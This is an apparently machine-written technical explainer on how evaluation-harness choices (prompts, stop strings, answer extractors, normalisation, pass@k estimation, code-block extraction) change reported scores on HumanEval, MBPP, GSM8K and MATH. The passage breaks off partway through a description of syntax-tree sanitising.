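# How evaluation-harness choices change reported scores on code and math benchmarks

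## How a model's text becomes a benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a method for checking answers, and a model's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. The model only produces text. A separate program, the evaluation harness, sends it each problem, checks whether the reply is correct and computes the percentage. On code and math benchmarks, a reply can run to several pages, and the harness has to find the program or final number in it before checking the answer.

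The harness can therefore mark a correct answer wrong, and two harnesses can give the same model different scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from a fixed set of model replies and got a different accuracy each time. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the same sensitivity to setup, drawing on the developers' three years of running the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular harness.

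### The four benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2021, two for code and two for math, recur throughout the literature on this problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem supplies the first line of a function and a docstring, a comment describing what the function should do. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then check whether the finished function returns the expected outputs for sample inputs. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short Python tasks, each with a brief description and three tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) set aside 500 of these tasks as the test set.

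*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Every final answer in MATH is inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. Many papers now test on only 500 of the 5,000 test problems, a subset known as MATH-500. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) kept these 500, chosen at random, for testing and used the other 4,500 as extra training data.

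| Benchmark | Test problems | Value of one problem, in percentage points | How the harness checks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | unit tests |
| MBPP | 500 | 0.20 | unit tests |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | comparison with a number |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 | comparison with an expression |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.20 | comparison with an expression |

HumanEval is so small that a three-point gap between two models amounts to five programs. The margins are even thinner near the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists GPT-5 (High), an OpenAI model from 2025, at 99.4%, three problems short of full marks. Researchers still use these tests for smaller models and for comparing training or generation methods, where the improvement is often a point or two.

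### From prompt to finished text

Two problems illustrate the process. The first, from HumanEval, is to write a function `incr_list` that adds one to every number in a list and returns the result. A correct body is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The second, from MATH, is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. The answer is (1 − √2)/2, which appears in the answer key as `\frac{1-\sqrt{2}}{2}`.

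The harness first writes the prompt, which should suit the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so the harness can give it the opening lines of `incr_list` and the model will write the body. A chat model has been trained further on conversations and normally receives its input in a chat template, which consists of special tokens marking whose turn it is and often a default system message. The prompt may also be zero-shot, with no worked examples, or few-shot, with worked examples before the problem. These examples show the model how to solve such problems and how to write down the answer, and the second effect can matter as much as the first.

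A zero-shot prompt has to ask for the answer format in words. The *math 500* prompt in the documentation for EvalScope, another evaluation harness, gives the problem and then asks the model to reason step by step and box its final answer. Without that request, a model might well solve the quadratic and finish with a plain sentence such as "The product is (1 − √2)/2." A harness that looks only for boxed answers would find none and record a failure.

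Next the model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, until it stops by itself or reaches the generation limit, the largest number of new tokens the harness allows for one answer. Suppose the limit is 256 tokens and the model needs 400 for the quadratic. It completes the square and takes the roots correctly but is cut off before it reaches the box, and the harness scores this the same way as a wrong answer. Verma's check for this problem is to count the replies that hit the limit and distrust the score if there are many.

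Generation can also end at a stop string, a piece of text that the harness treats as the end of the answer. Base models need something like this because they tend to keep writing after the task is done. Chen and colleagues stopped their model whenever a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, since any of these meant that the function was over. The rule works for the one-line solution of `incr_list`, but it breaks a correct solution that calls a helper function `add_one` and defines it underneath. The harness cuts the text at the helper's `def`, so the program crashes on an undefined name.

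Without stop strings, a base model may box the right answer to a quadratic, then invent a new problem and box an answer to that too. A harness that reads the last box will then extract the wrong expression. In *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran all their tests without stop strings and acknowledged that this may have lowered the results of the one base model they tested.

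### From text to a verdict

The grader then scores the text. In math, an extractor picks out the answer, normalisation rewrites it in a standard form, and an equivalence check compares it with the answer key. In code, unit tests replace the equivalence check.

Older code harnesses can fail to extract the code from a chat model's reply. Asked for `incr_list`, a chat model typically writes an introductory sentence, then the whole function between two markdown fences (lines of three backticks that mark a code block), and sometimes an explanation. A harness that pastes this reply under the prompt and runs the result gets a syntax error from the introductory sentence, so even a correct function never runs. Shu and colleagues describe a typical repair. Their harness joins the prompt and the reply, removes the fences, and then uses syntax-tree extraction, which parses the text as a Python program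 and keeps the required function and what it depends on.

Math extractors can fail on smaller formatting details. The key's answer to the quadratic contains nested braces, so a rule that reads from `\boxed{` to the next closing brace returns `\frac{1-\sqrt{2`, which doesn't match the key. The extractor in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by counting braces until they balance. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, often unboxed, so extractors rely on cues such as an agreed marker or the last number in the reply. Verma found that a looser rule, which searched for phrases like "answer is" and for equals signs, sometimes returned a number from the middle of the calculation.

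Once the extractor has an answer, normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as a dollar sign or the ".0" in 18.0. In LaTeX, `\dfrac` prints a larger fraction than `\frac` but means the same thing, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two as equal. A harness that compares raw strings, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* does on MATH-500, would reject a correct answer to the quadratic for using `\dfrac` instead of `\frac`. Trimming the blank space from the start of a reply changes nothing in a math answer, but it can break code, because Python uses indentation to tell which lines belong to a function. If the harness trims the four spaces before `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, the line falls outside `incr_list`, which no longer runs.

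Some correct answers still differ from the key after extraction and normalisation. A model could reasonably write the product as `\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}`, which symbolic algebra accepts even though string comparison rejects it. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes using Math-Verify, a program that converts both answers into expressions for the algebra library SymPy and compares those. The decimal −0.207 is a harder case, since a teacher might accept it but a strict symbolic check will not. Answers that contain words are harder still. *TinyV* (2025) examined correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that language differences were the most common cause, ahead of formatting and notation. Some harnesses therefore use a second language model to compare answers.

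Unit tests check a program's behavior, however it is written, so the score depends on the quality of the tests. Austin and colleagues found that the tests for some MBPP tasks expected odd results, such as a decimal truncated to a whole number, so a program that returned the exact value would fail. More often, tests are too lenient because they try too few inputs to expose every mistake. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reran models on HumanEval with a much larger set of tests, almost all of their scores fell.

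Last comes the average. For math it is accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. (A right answer from faulty reasoning counts as correct.) For code the usual figure is pass@1, the estimated share of problems that one sampled program solves. Chen and colleagues defined it as a case of a more general measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If the harness draws n programs for a problem and c of them pass the tests, the estimate for that problem is

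pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = 1 this reduces to c/n, and the benchmark score is the mean over all problems. They drew 200 programs per problem. With only one, chance plays a larger part: Codex-12B, their largest model, solved `incr_list` about nine times in ten, so a single draw would give it zero on that problem in one run out of ten. Averaging introduces no grading mistakes of its own, but it does hide the earlier ones. A lost helper function and a truly wrong program both cost 0.61 points on HumanEval, and the final percentage gives no way to tell them apart.

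### How grading errors change a score

All of these failures fall into two classes. A missed answer is a correct answer that the grader scores as wrong. False credit is a wrong answer that it scores as right. Let a be the true share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers that the grader misses, and f the share of wrong answers that it credits. The grader accepts a(1 − m) from the correct answers and (1 − a)f from the wrong ones, so

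reported score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose two models both answer 70% of problems correctly, and the grader never gives false credit, so a = 0.70 and f = 0 for both. The first model often writes its answers in a form the extractor wasn't designed to handle, so the grader marks 20% of its correct answers wrong. The second model's format suits the extractor, and the grader marks only 2% of its correct answers wrong. The reported scores are 0.70 × 0.80 = 56.0% and 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%. This 12.6-point gap, equivalent to about 21 problems on HumanEval, comes entirely from the difference in how often the grader misses correct answers. Such a difference could also reverse a ranking. If the first model improved to 80% correct, its reported score would rise only to 64.0%, still below the second model's 68.6%, even though its true accuracy would be ten points higher.

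Setting f to zero is plausible for math. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that rule-based math checkers err mostly by missing correct answers, while unit tests err mostly by crediting wrong programs. In one study of MATH-500, a rule-based checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and gave no false credit. When a grader makes both errors, they shift the score in opposite directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for language models acting as judges and show that the reported score is too high for models whose true accuracy a is below f/(m + f) and too low for models above it. With f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, this threshold is 75%.

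The natural response is to run every model through the same harness. This helps less than one might hope. If m and f are equal for two models, the equation gives

reported gap = (1 − m − f) × true gap.

If m and f are equal across models, the grader cannot create a gap where none exists or reverse the models' order (as long as m + f is below 1), but it does shrink real differences. With m = 0.20 and f = 0, a true gap of ten points appears as eight. Using the same grader for every model does not guarantee that m and f are equal. The two models in the example shared a grader, but m still differed between them, so sharing it did not remove the error from the comparison.

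There is little reason to expect two models to have the same m, because m depends on how a model writes as well as on the grader's rules. It even varies across problem sets for a single model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one rule-based checker missed 5% of a model's correct answers on one set of math problems and 14% on another. The difference could easily be larger between a model that has learned to box its answers and one that has not.

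If m and f are known, one can solve the equation for the true share:

a = (reported score − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the first model in the example, this gives 0.56/0.80, or 70%, which is the correct score. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two error rates from a sample of hand-graded replies. In one of their cases, about 200 such replies narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the true score to less than ten points, which is useful for a rough correction but far too wide to separate models two points apart. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), error rates estimated from one model's replies can be applied to other models only under a "judge-invariance assumption", that the grader errs at the same rates on every model. This assumption may not hold for models that format their answers differently.

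## 2021–2022: The first code and math tests and their scoring rules

A grader's error rate depends on how the model writes, and the first harnesses for these benchmarks had to handle only one way of writing. Language models in 2021 mostly just continued a text, so a harness could supply the start of a function or a solution and let the model finish it. Most of the scoring rules from 2021 and 2022 follow from this setup, and many are still in the code that researchers run today.

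### HumanEval: continue, cut and run

A HumanEval prompt is the start of a Python file, with any imports, the function's first line and its docstring. Chen and colleagues let the model continue from there until it produced a stop string. Users of *human eval*, the released code, submit only the continuation. The harness then builds a file from the prompt, the continuation, the problem's tests and a last line that runs the tests on the function, such as `check(incr_list)`. It runs the file under a time limit and records a pass, a timeout or a failure. Chen and colleagues ran the programs in a sandbox because a generated program might delete files or open a network connection.

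The harness has to put the prompt back because the continuation starts partway through a function and, for `incr_list`, may be only a single indented line. This works only if the continuation begins inside the function. If the model starts a new line and writes `def incr_list` again, the harness cuts at the `def` and keeps nothing, leaving a function with only a docstring. Python accepts this function, but it returns nothing and fails the tests.

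In each of the five stop strings, a line break comes directly before the keyword or comment sign. Code inside a function is indented, so an `if` in the function body doesn't trigger the cut, but an `if` at the left margin does, because it means that the function is over. Other code at the left margin doesn't trigger the cut. If a model finishes `incr_list` correctly and then adds an `assert` line with a wrong expected value, the harness runs that line too, and the correct function fails.

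### Estimating pass@k

If pass@k is measured by drawing k programs per problem and checking whether any of them passes, each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Because a sampled program passes or fails partly by luck, the result can change a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues' formula in effect covers every possible group of k among the n programs drawn. If c of the n programs pass, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) groups contain only failures, so the share of groups with at least one passing program is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

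This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. If each program passes with probability p, all k programs in a given group fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction of groups in which every program fails is an average over all the groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

If two of five programs pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Putting the observed pass rate, 2/5, into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased. It is too low on average because it allows the same failing program to fill both places in a pair.

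The choice of k can change a reported score greatly. In one HumanEval problem, the model receives a function that scrambles a string and must write the function that unscrambles it. Codex-12B solved this with probability 0.005, which corresponds to c = 1 correct program in n = 200. Pass@1 is then 0.5% and pass@100 is 50%, because half of all possible groups of 100 include the correct program. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

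The number of programs sampled per problem, n, affects the noise in a score but not its expected value. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that n varies widely between models' reports. StarCoder's evaluation, for instance, used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid API. Sampling noise is greatest when every problem has a pass rate of one half. The standard error of a HumanEval score from sampling alone is then 3.9 points with one program per problem, 0.9 with 20 and 0.3 with 200, so a two-point lead between single-sample scores could easily be due to chance.

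Temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are, shifts the expected score. For one Codex model of 679 million parameters, the best value was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues also tested two rival models, GPT-Neo at three temperatures and GPT-J at two, and reported each model's best result. Choosing the best of several runs on the test itself raises the score slightly, so someone who runs GPT-J once at a fixed temperature may not reproduce the published 11.6%.

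### MBPP: visible tests and an end marker

Each HumanEval prompt contains the function's first line, which fixes its name and arguments. MBPP has only a short description of each function, so Austin and colleagues included the tests in the prompt. One prompt contains a request for a function to find the smallest missing element in a sorted array, followed by three assertions that the code should satisfy. The first is `assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 0, 6) == 7`. The description doesn't include the name `smallest_missing` or the two extra arguments, so a model given only the description would almost certainly fail the tests, even if its code found the missing element correctly.

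The harness grades with the same three tests that the model sees, so a program could pass by returning the three expected values. Austin and colleagues checked for this by running solutions on further tests that the model had not seen, and the solutions usually passed.

The prompt puts worked examples in the same layout before the task, taken from ten problems that Austin and colleagues set aside for this purpose. Given several tasks with their programs, a base model will write a program for the last task and may well go on to generate another task. HumanEval's stop strings don't suit this layout, because the answer itself begins with `def` at the left margin. The usual MBPP prompt instead ends every worked program with the marker `[DONE]`. The model copies the marker after its own program, and the harness cuts the output there. This keeps any helper function below the main one, which HumanEval's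 rules would cut off.

Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs per MBPP problem, and their headline result of 59.6% is the share of problems that at least one of the 80 solved. In Chen and colleagues' notation this is pass@80, so it isn't comparable to pass@1 scores. Austin and colleagues also corrected a subset of the problems by hand, fixing ambiguous descriptions, unusual arguments and tests that didn't match the text. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the few-shot score rose from 63% to 79%. Papers use both versions of MBPP, so readers need to know which one a score comes from to interpret a gap of that size.

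By 2022 researchers were also running MBPP in HumanEval's style. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) put each description into a docstring, took the function's name from the tests, and used no worked examples. One of its prompts begins `def sum_range_list(list1 : list, m : int, n : int) -> int:`, which also gives the model the argument types. In MBPP's original prompt, the model has to infer them from the assertions.

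### Answer markers in GSM8K and MATH

A code harness runs the code a model writes, but a math harness has to find the final answer within the model's reasoning. Having the model write only the final number would avoid this search, but when Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to do so, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Every solution in the GSM8K data files ends with four hash signs and the answer, for example `#### 616`. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models on about 7,500 of these solutions before testing them. The models could therefore learn to put the answer after the hash signs, and the harness only had to extract what followed them.

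The training solutions also contained calculator annotations such as `<<4*2=8>>`. When a model began one during the test, a calculator filled in the result instead of the model. Google's Minerva models had no calculator, as Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues noted in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). GSM8K scores from the two papers therefore measure slightly different things, since only the Minerva models did all their own arithmetic.

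MATH marks the final answer with `\boxed{}`. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, copied nine extractors from public repositories at fixed versions, including the one from the original MATH code. That extractor reads the last `\boxed{}` and returns nothing if there is no box. The position matters because a solution can contain several boxes. In one of Minerva's published solutions, the model boxes 11 and 7 as the values of two unknowns and then boxes their sum, 18, which is the answer.

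Hendrycks and colleagues made the MATH answer key as uniform as they could so that they could grade by comparing strings. Probabilities are simplified fractions, polynomials run from the highest power to the lowest, and coefficients stand directly before the variable, as in 5x. A model trained on the MATH training problems can learn these conventions, but one that has never seen them may write 5*x and be marked wrong.

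The grader then normalises both strings. It removes spaces and some units, fills in missing braces, and rewrites a plain 1/2 as a LaTeX fraction. If the key is `\frac{1}{2}`, the answers `\dfrac12`, `1/2` and `0.5` all match. The code treats `0.5` as a special case and has no general rule for decimals, so `0.25` does not match `\frac{1}{4}`.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models on many tasks, removed the box from MATH answers and left the value between dollar signs. In the version without reasoning, the prompt ends with `Answer: $`, and the model needs to write only the value and a closing dollar sign. Leaving out the reasoning did little to lower scores at the time, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their models did worse when they wrote a solution before the answer. Later models gain a great deal from writing out their steps, so their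 scores from this prompt would be hard to compare with scores from a prompt that asks for a full solution.

### Minerva's closing sentence

Minerva is a family of models that Google trained further on mathematical web pages and papers. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. Each example solution boxes its answer, as in the dataset, and then adds a sentence such as `Final Answer: The final answer is $24$. I hope it is correct.` The extractor takes the text between "is" and "I hope" and does not check the box, so a model that boxed the right answer and stopped there would score zero.

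The closing phrase "I hope it is correct" marks where the answer ends, since it is unlikely to occur inside an answer. A period alone can't do this because answers such as 3.5 contain one.

Lewkowycz and colleagues chose the four full solutions in their prompt from eight random examples. They discarded examples with drawing commands and picked four that left room for most problems within 1,024 tokens, so that they could also test models that accept only short inputs. If a prompt was still too long, the harness cut it from the left, which removed part of the first worked example and kept the question intact. The model could write up to 512 tokens in response.

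Minerva's normalisation goes further than the original MATH code. It keeps only what follows the last equals sign, turns 100,000 into 100000, and deletes a list of words that includes "mph", "inches", "students" and "meals". Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote these rules after reading answer keys and the outputs of two models, Minerva and OpenAI's davinci-002, so the list probably fits those two models better than a later model that phrases its answers differently.

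If the strings still differ, the harness parses both with SymPy, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. A result of zero counts as a match, and a simplification that takes more than five seconds counts as a mismatch. On MATH, this step raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva from 26.5% to 27.6% and that of davinci-002 from 18.7% to 19.1%, which widened Minerva's lead from 7.8 to 8.5 points. String comparison missed correct answers at slightly different rates for the two models, rejecting about 4% of the answers that SymPy accepted from Minerva and about 2% of those it accepted from davinci-002.

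Normalisation also affects Minerva's highest scores, which come from majority voting. For the largest model, Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each MATH problem and graded the most common final answer. This gave 50.3%, compared with 33.6% for a single solution. The vote depends on the grader's rules because `1,000` and `1000` must be counted as the same answer. A paper that compares the 50.3% with another model's single-solution score credits Minerva with almost 17 points that come from voting.

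### What worked examples teach

A base model given only a competition problem might continue with another problem, because competition pages often list problems one after another. Putting four solved problems first makes a solution the more likely continuation. The examples also affect the answer format. If all four solutions end with the same sentence, the model will probably end its own solution with that sentence too.

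The examples also show the model where to stop. In Minerva's prompt, the word "Problem:" and a new problem follow each solution, so a base model tends to write "Problem:" after its own solution. The harness can use that word as a stop string. GSM8K prompts often alternate "Question:" and "Answer:", and harnesses for them stop at "Question:".

A few examples in the prompt can be enough to teach a model the task and the answer format. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which scored 14.1% with four examples, and trained it on MATH's training problems. It then scored between 12.9% and 13.4%, depending on the prompt, so it apparently learned nothing useful about the task or the format from the training. PaLM 8B, the general model from which they had made this Minerva, improved from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%. Some of that gain may come from better math and some from more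 reliable formatting, but accuracy doesn't measure the two separately.

The number of examples was never standardized. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* used eight for MATH, twice as many as Minerva's prompt. For GSM8K, EvalScope now uses four by default, while Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses ten.

This kind of harness tests both whether a model can solve the problem and whether it copies the layout of the examples. Treating the score as a measure of problem-solving alone assumes that the model will reliably copy the layout. That was reasonable for base models, which are trained to continue text in the style in which it began. The assumption is much weaker for a chat model, which may keep to its own style whatever the examples look like, and so can solve every problem and still score zero under Minerva's rule.

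### Strict-match and flexible-extract

The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness) turns these rules into settings. Each benchmark is a task with a configuration file that names the dataset and sets the prompt, the number of worked examples, the stop strings and the scoring method. *Your First Task*, a guide from EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the harness, shows how to write such a file for a GSM8K-style task. The 2021 and 2022 rules carry over almost unchanged. The HumanEval task uses Chen and colleagues' five stop strings, the MBPP task stops at `[DONE]`, and a MATH task named `minerva_math` uses Minerva's four examples and closing sentence.

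EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* lists four scoring steps: filter, score, reduce and aggregate. A filter extracts the answer from the model's output or cleans the output in some other way. The harness then compares the filtered text with the answer key, combines repeated runs of the same problem, and averages over problems. A task can have several sets of filters, and according to the documentation, each set produces its own row in the results from the same model outputs.

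GSM8K has two such rows, strict-match and flexible-extract. Strict-match looks for the first number after the dataset's marker. Oumi, a library for training models, uses the regular expression `#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)` for the same rule. The expression matches four hash signs, a space, an optional minus sign, and then digits, periods and commas. It doesn't allow a dollar sign, so it finds nothing in `#### $616`.

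Flexible-extract ignores the marker and takes the last number in the text, which Lyu describes as the last run of two or more digits, dollar signs, periods or commas, or else a run of digits. When either rule finds nothing, the harness normally records the string `[invalid]`, which matches no key. Otherwise it removes commas, dollar signs and a final period before comparing the answer with the key.

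One GSM8K problem is a good test of both rules. Mrs. Lim sells 176 gallons of milk at $3.50 each and keeps 24 gallons, and the question is how much she earned. The reference answer is 616. All three replies below are correct.

| End of the reply | Strict-match reads | Flexible-extract reads |
|---|---|---|
| `176 x 3.50 = 616` and, on a new line, `#### 616` | 616: correct | 616: correct |
| `So her revenue was $616.` | `[invalid]`: missed answer | `$616.`, cleaned to 616: correct |
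| `#### 616` and, on a new line, `She has 24 gallons left.` | 616: correct | 24: missed answer |

Each rule accepts two of the three replies, so both rows would show 67% for a model that solved every problem, even though the rules score two of the replies differently.

Strict-match missed the answer in the second reply only because the model didn't copy the layout of the worked examples. If a model's flexible-extract score is far above its strict-match score, the model can probably do the problems but doesn't write the marker. In the third reply, strict-match finds the answer and flexible-extract misses it. Strict-match takes the first marked number and ignores everything after it, while flexible-extract works only if the model writes no other number after its answer.

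The looser rule can also give credit to a wrong solution that happens to end with the right number. Lyu points out that its pattern accepts punctuation without any digits. If a reply ends with `616 dollars...`, the last match is the three periods, and the harness compares those with the key.

The same named rule can give different scores if the task file changes. EleutherAI's *Releases* page, for example, lists an update to the parsing and prompts for GSM8K. Lyu avoided this uncertainty by recording the commit, b733598, from which he copied the two rules.

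### Which rules are still in use

Both GSM8K rules were still in use in 2026. EleutherAI released *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a new version of the harness, in May, and Lyu ran strict-match and flexible-extract on model outputs later that year. Lyu also found a strict and a flexible GSM8K rule in the reward code of verl, a reinforcement learning library, and Oumi's code is a lightly modified copy of verl's. XTuner, another training library, offers the same choice and uses the strict rule by default. To save time, it searches only the last 300 characters of a reply. The extractor in these libraries determines which answers are rewarded during training, so a model can learn to write the marker.

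The way a model learns about the marker before a test has changed. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that gives no worked examples and asks the model to reason step by step and put the final number after `####`. EvalScope keeps four worked examples for GSM8K but asks for the answer in a box, which was originally MATH's convention. GSM8K scores from EvalScope and strict-match therefore depend on the model following different answer formats.

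The original MATH rules are also still in use. Lyu ran the last-box reader and found that the extractor in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that trains models by reinforcement learning, uses the same method. According to its page, *is_equiv*, a function in the AG2 library for building AI agents, comes from the MATH code and ignores differences in units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX.

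The evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models from 2024, has an extractor that tries several patterns in turn on free-form answers. According to Lyu, it first looks for Minerva's sentence, in the form of "final answer is", an expression in dollar signs and "I hope". If that fails, it tries the last box, then phrases such as "the answer is", and finally the last number. Few models would write Minerva's sentence unless the prompt contained Minerva's examples, so the first pattern probably matches nothing in most current tests. It does no harm there, and it lets the same code read outputs from the older prompt.

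For code, pass@k has changed less than the procedure around it. EvalScope still reports it for HumanEval, with a time limit of four seconds per problem. Some 2026 papers on diffusion language models leave out stop strings. EvalScope also extracts the program from a markdown code block if the reply contains one, a step that Chen and colleagues didn't need for Codex.

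## 2023–2024: Chat models and the extraction of code

HumanEval's 2021 rules fail on chat models, which usually reply with a complete function inside a markdown fence, surrounded by some prose. The fence has to be removed along with the prose, because backticks are a syntax error in Python 3. A harness that still uses the 2021 stop strings also cuts the reply at its `def`, where the model repeats the function's first line from the prompt. The repetition would otherwise be harmless, because a second definition of a function such as `incr_list` replaces the first.

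A chat model that always replies this way scores zero no matter how well it programs. That score is obviously wrong, so developers wrote extractors to recover the code. But every extraction rule also damages some correct replies, which leaves smaller errors that are harder to notice.

### Early attempts to reproduce scores

MetaMask's *code-eval* is a copy of HumanEval scripts that the developer abacaj wrote for open models such as StarCoder and WizardCoder. According to its FAQ, some scores differ from the official ones because it was "not obvious or published what prompt or processing the official models used". The original project's description, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, gives the same explanation. The developer tried to reproduce the official numbers anyway and in many cases got very close. A close match doesn't prove the two procedures were the same, since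 the effects of a stricter prompt and a looser extractor could cancel out.

The repository has seven evaluation scripts for different models. WizardCoder and OpenCoderPlus return markdown, so an extra program extracts the code from their replies. Some base models instead get a filter that removes repeated output. All the scores appear in one table, although different scripts produced them. This is probably fairer than applying one unsuitable rule to every model, but a reader who sees only the table can't tell how much each model gained from its own script.

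Independent results for StarCoder on the same 164 problems differ by up to 2.4 points, partly because of the sampling method. The model scores 34.6% in the repository. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* reports 34.1% when the model always picks the most likely next token and 32.2% when the harness samples 200 programs per problem.

### Choosing a fenced block

The simplest extractor takes the text between an opening and a closing code fence. This is enough for a reply with one code block, but many replies have several, so the harness needs a rule for choosing among them.

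| Rule | Reply that it rescues | Reply that it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| First block | the function, then a block of example calls | an install command, then the function |
| Last block | a first draft, then a corrected function | the function, then a block of example calls |
| Longest block | an install command, the function, one example call | a two-line function, then ten lines of tests |
| All blocks joined | a helper in one block, the main function in another | the function, then a shell command for running it |

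The exact search pattern also affects which code is extracted. *validate_and_run_code.py*, a script on the code-hosting site DagsHub, accepts a block only if it is labeled `python` and its first line begins with `def`. It accepts the function `incr_list` on its own but rejects it when an import line comes first, as is common in Python files.

The extractor in inclusionAI's *AReaL*, a system for training models by reinforcement learning, allows imports but requires a closing fence. It still finds the code if the generation limit cuts off the explanation that follows, because the block has already closed, but it finds nothing if the model finishes the function and stops without closing the fence. Treating the end of the reply as a closing fence would recover that function with little risk, since a program cut off halfway would fail its tests anyway.

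AReaL's pattern also removes the indentation of the first line in the code block. This doesn't matter for a whole function, but it breaks a reply whose block contains only the indented body of `incr_list`, even if a harness then appends that body to the prompt.

Some harnesses ask the model again when a reply contains several code blocks, instead of choosing one. Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, where they needed valid programs for security scanners. If a reply had one block, they checked its contents with Python's parser. They also required the syntax tree to be more than two levels high, which excludes trivial text such as a single English word, which can parse as a variable name. If a reply had several blocks or failed the check, they asked the model to output only the code, with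 up to two retries. If those failed, they started again with a new reply.

This suits a study of security flaws, but it would distort pass@1, because the model could correct a bug while reformatting its answer. Bruni and colleagues also removed prompts that often gave no usable code. On a coding benchmark, the same step would raise the score by excluding problems on which the model or the extractor does badly.

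### Putting the prompt back

After extracting the code, a harness may need to put the prompt back in front of it. EvalPlus, the toolkit released with *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, leaves this to the user, who can submit a `completion` (the function body without the prompt) or a `solution` (a program that runs by itself). If a submission contains both, EvalPlus uses the `solution`. A harness that receives unedited chat replies has to determine which kind each reply contains.

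One method is signature injection. If the harness doesn't find `def incr_list` in the reply, it adds the function's first line above the code. This makes a reply with only an indented body runnable, but it breaks a correct reply such as `incr_list = lambda l: [i + 1 for i in l]`, which defines the function without using `def`. The code after the added line isn't indented, so Python stops with an error.

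Putting back the whole prompt is safer for HumanEval, because some prompts contain code that the solution needs. In the problem about unscrambling a string, the prompt includes the scrambling function, which rotates each group of three letters by one place. Two more rotations restore the original, so a correct solution can call the scrambling function twice. A chat model may return only this short solution, which crashes unless the harness puts the prompt back.

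Putting the whole prompt before a reply can still break code that was already complete. Python allows `from __future__ import annotations` only at the top of a file, so a program that starts with this line runs by itself but fails when placed below a HumanEval prompt. A harness could try to parse the reply by itself first and add the prompt only if parsing fails. That wouldn't help with the unscrambling problem, where the short solution parses but fails when it runs.

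The BigCode harness, from the research collaboration that produced StarCoder, cuts the model's text at the first stop string and joins the text before it to the prompt. Its HumanEval list adds new stop strings to those from 2021, including a line that starts with three backticks. This removes the closing fence when a model writes only the function body and then a fence. But if the model writes an introduction and opens a fence on the next line, the harness keeps only the introduction. BigCode has a separate version of HumanEval for chat models, which puts each problem into the model's chat template.

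EvalPlus's larger test sets also run inside the BigCode harness, so two papers can report scores on the same problems and tests even though the code was extracted by different rules.

### Syntax-tree extraction

EvalPlus includes a cleaning tool called `evalplus.sanitize`, for replies that contain sentences or unfinished extra code. A developer named didi (2024), in *utils.py*, adapted this sanitizer, and the adaptation shows how syntax-tree extraction works:

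1. It tries every run of two or more consecutive lines in the reply and keeps the longest one that Python can parse, not counting blank lines. Fences and English sentences usually don't parse, so they mark the edges of the code.
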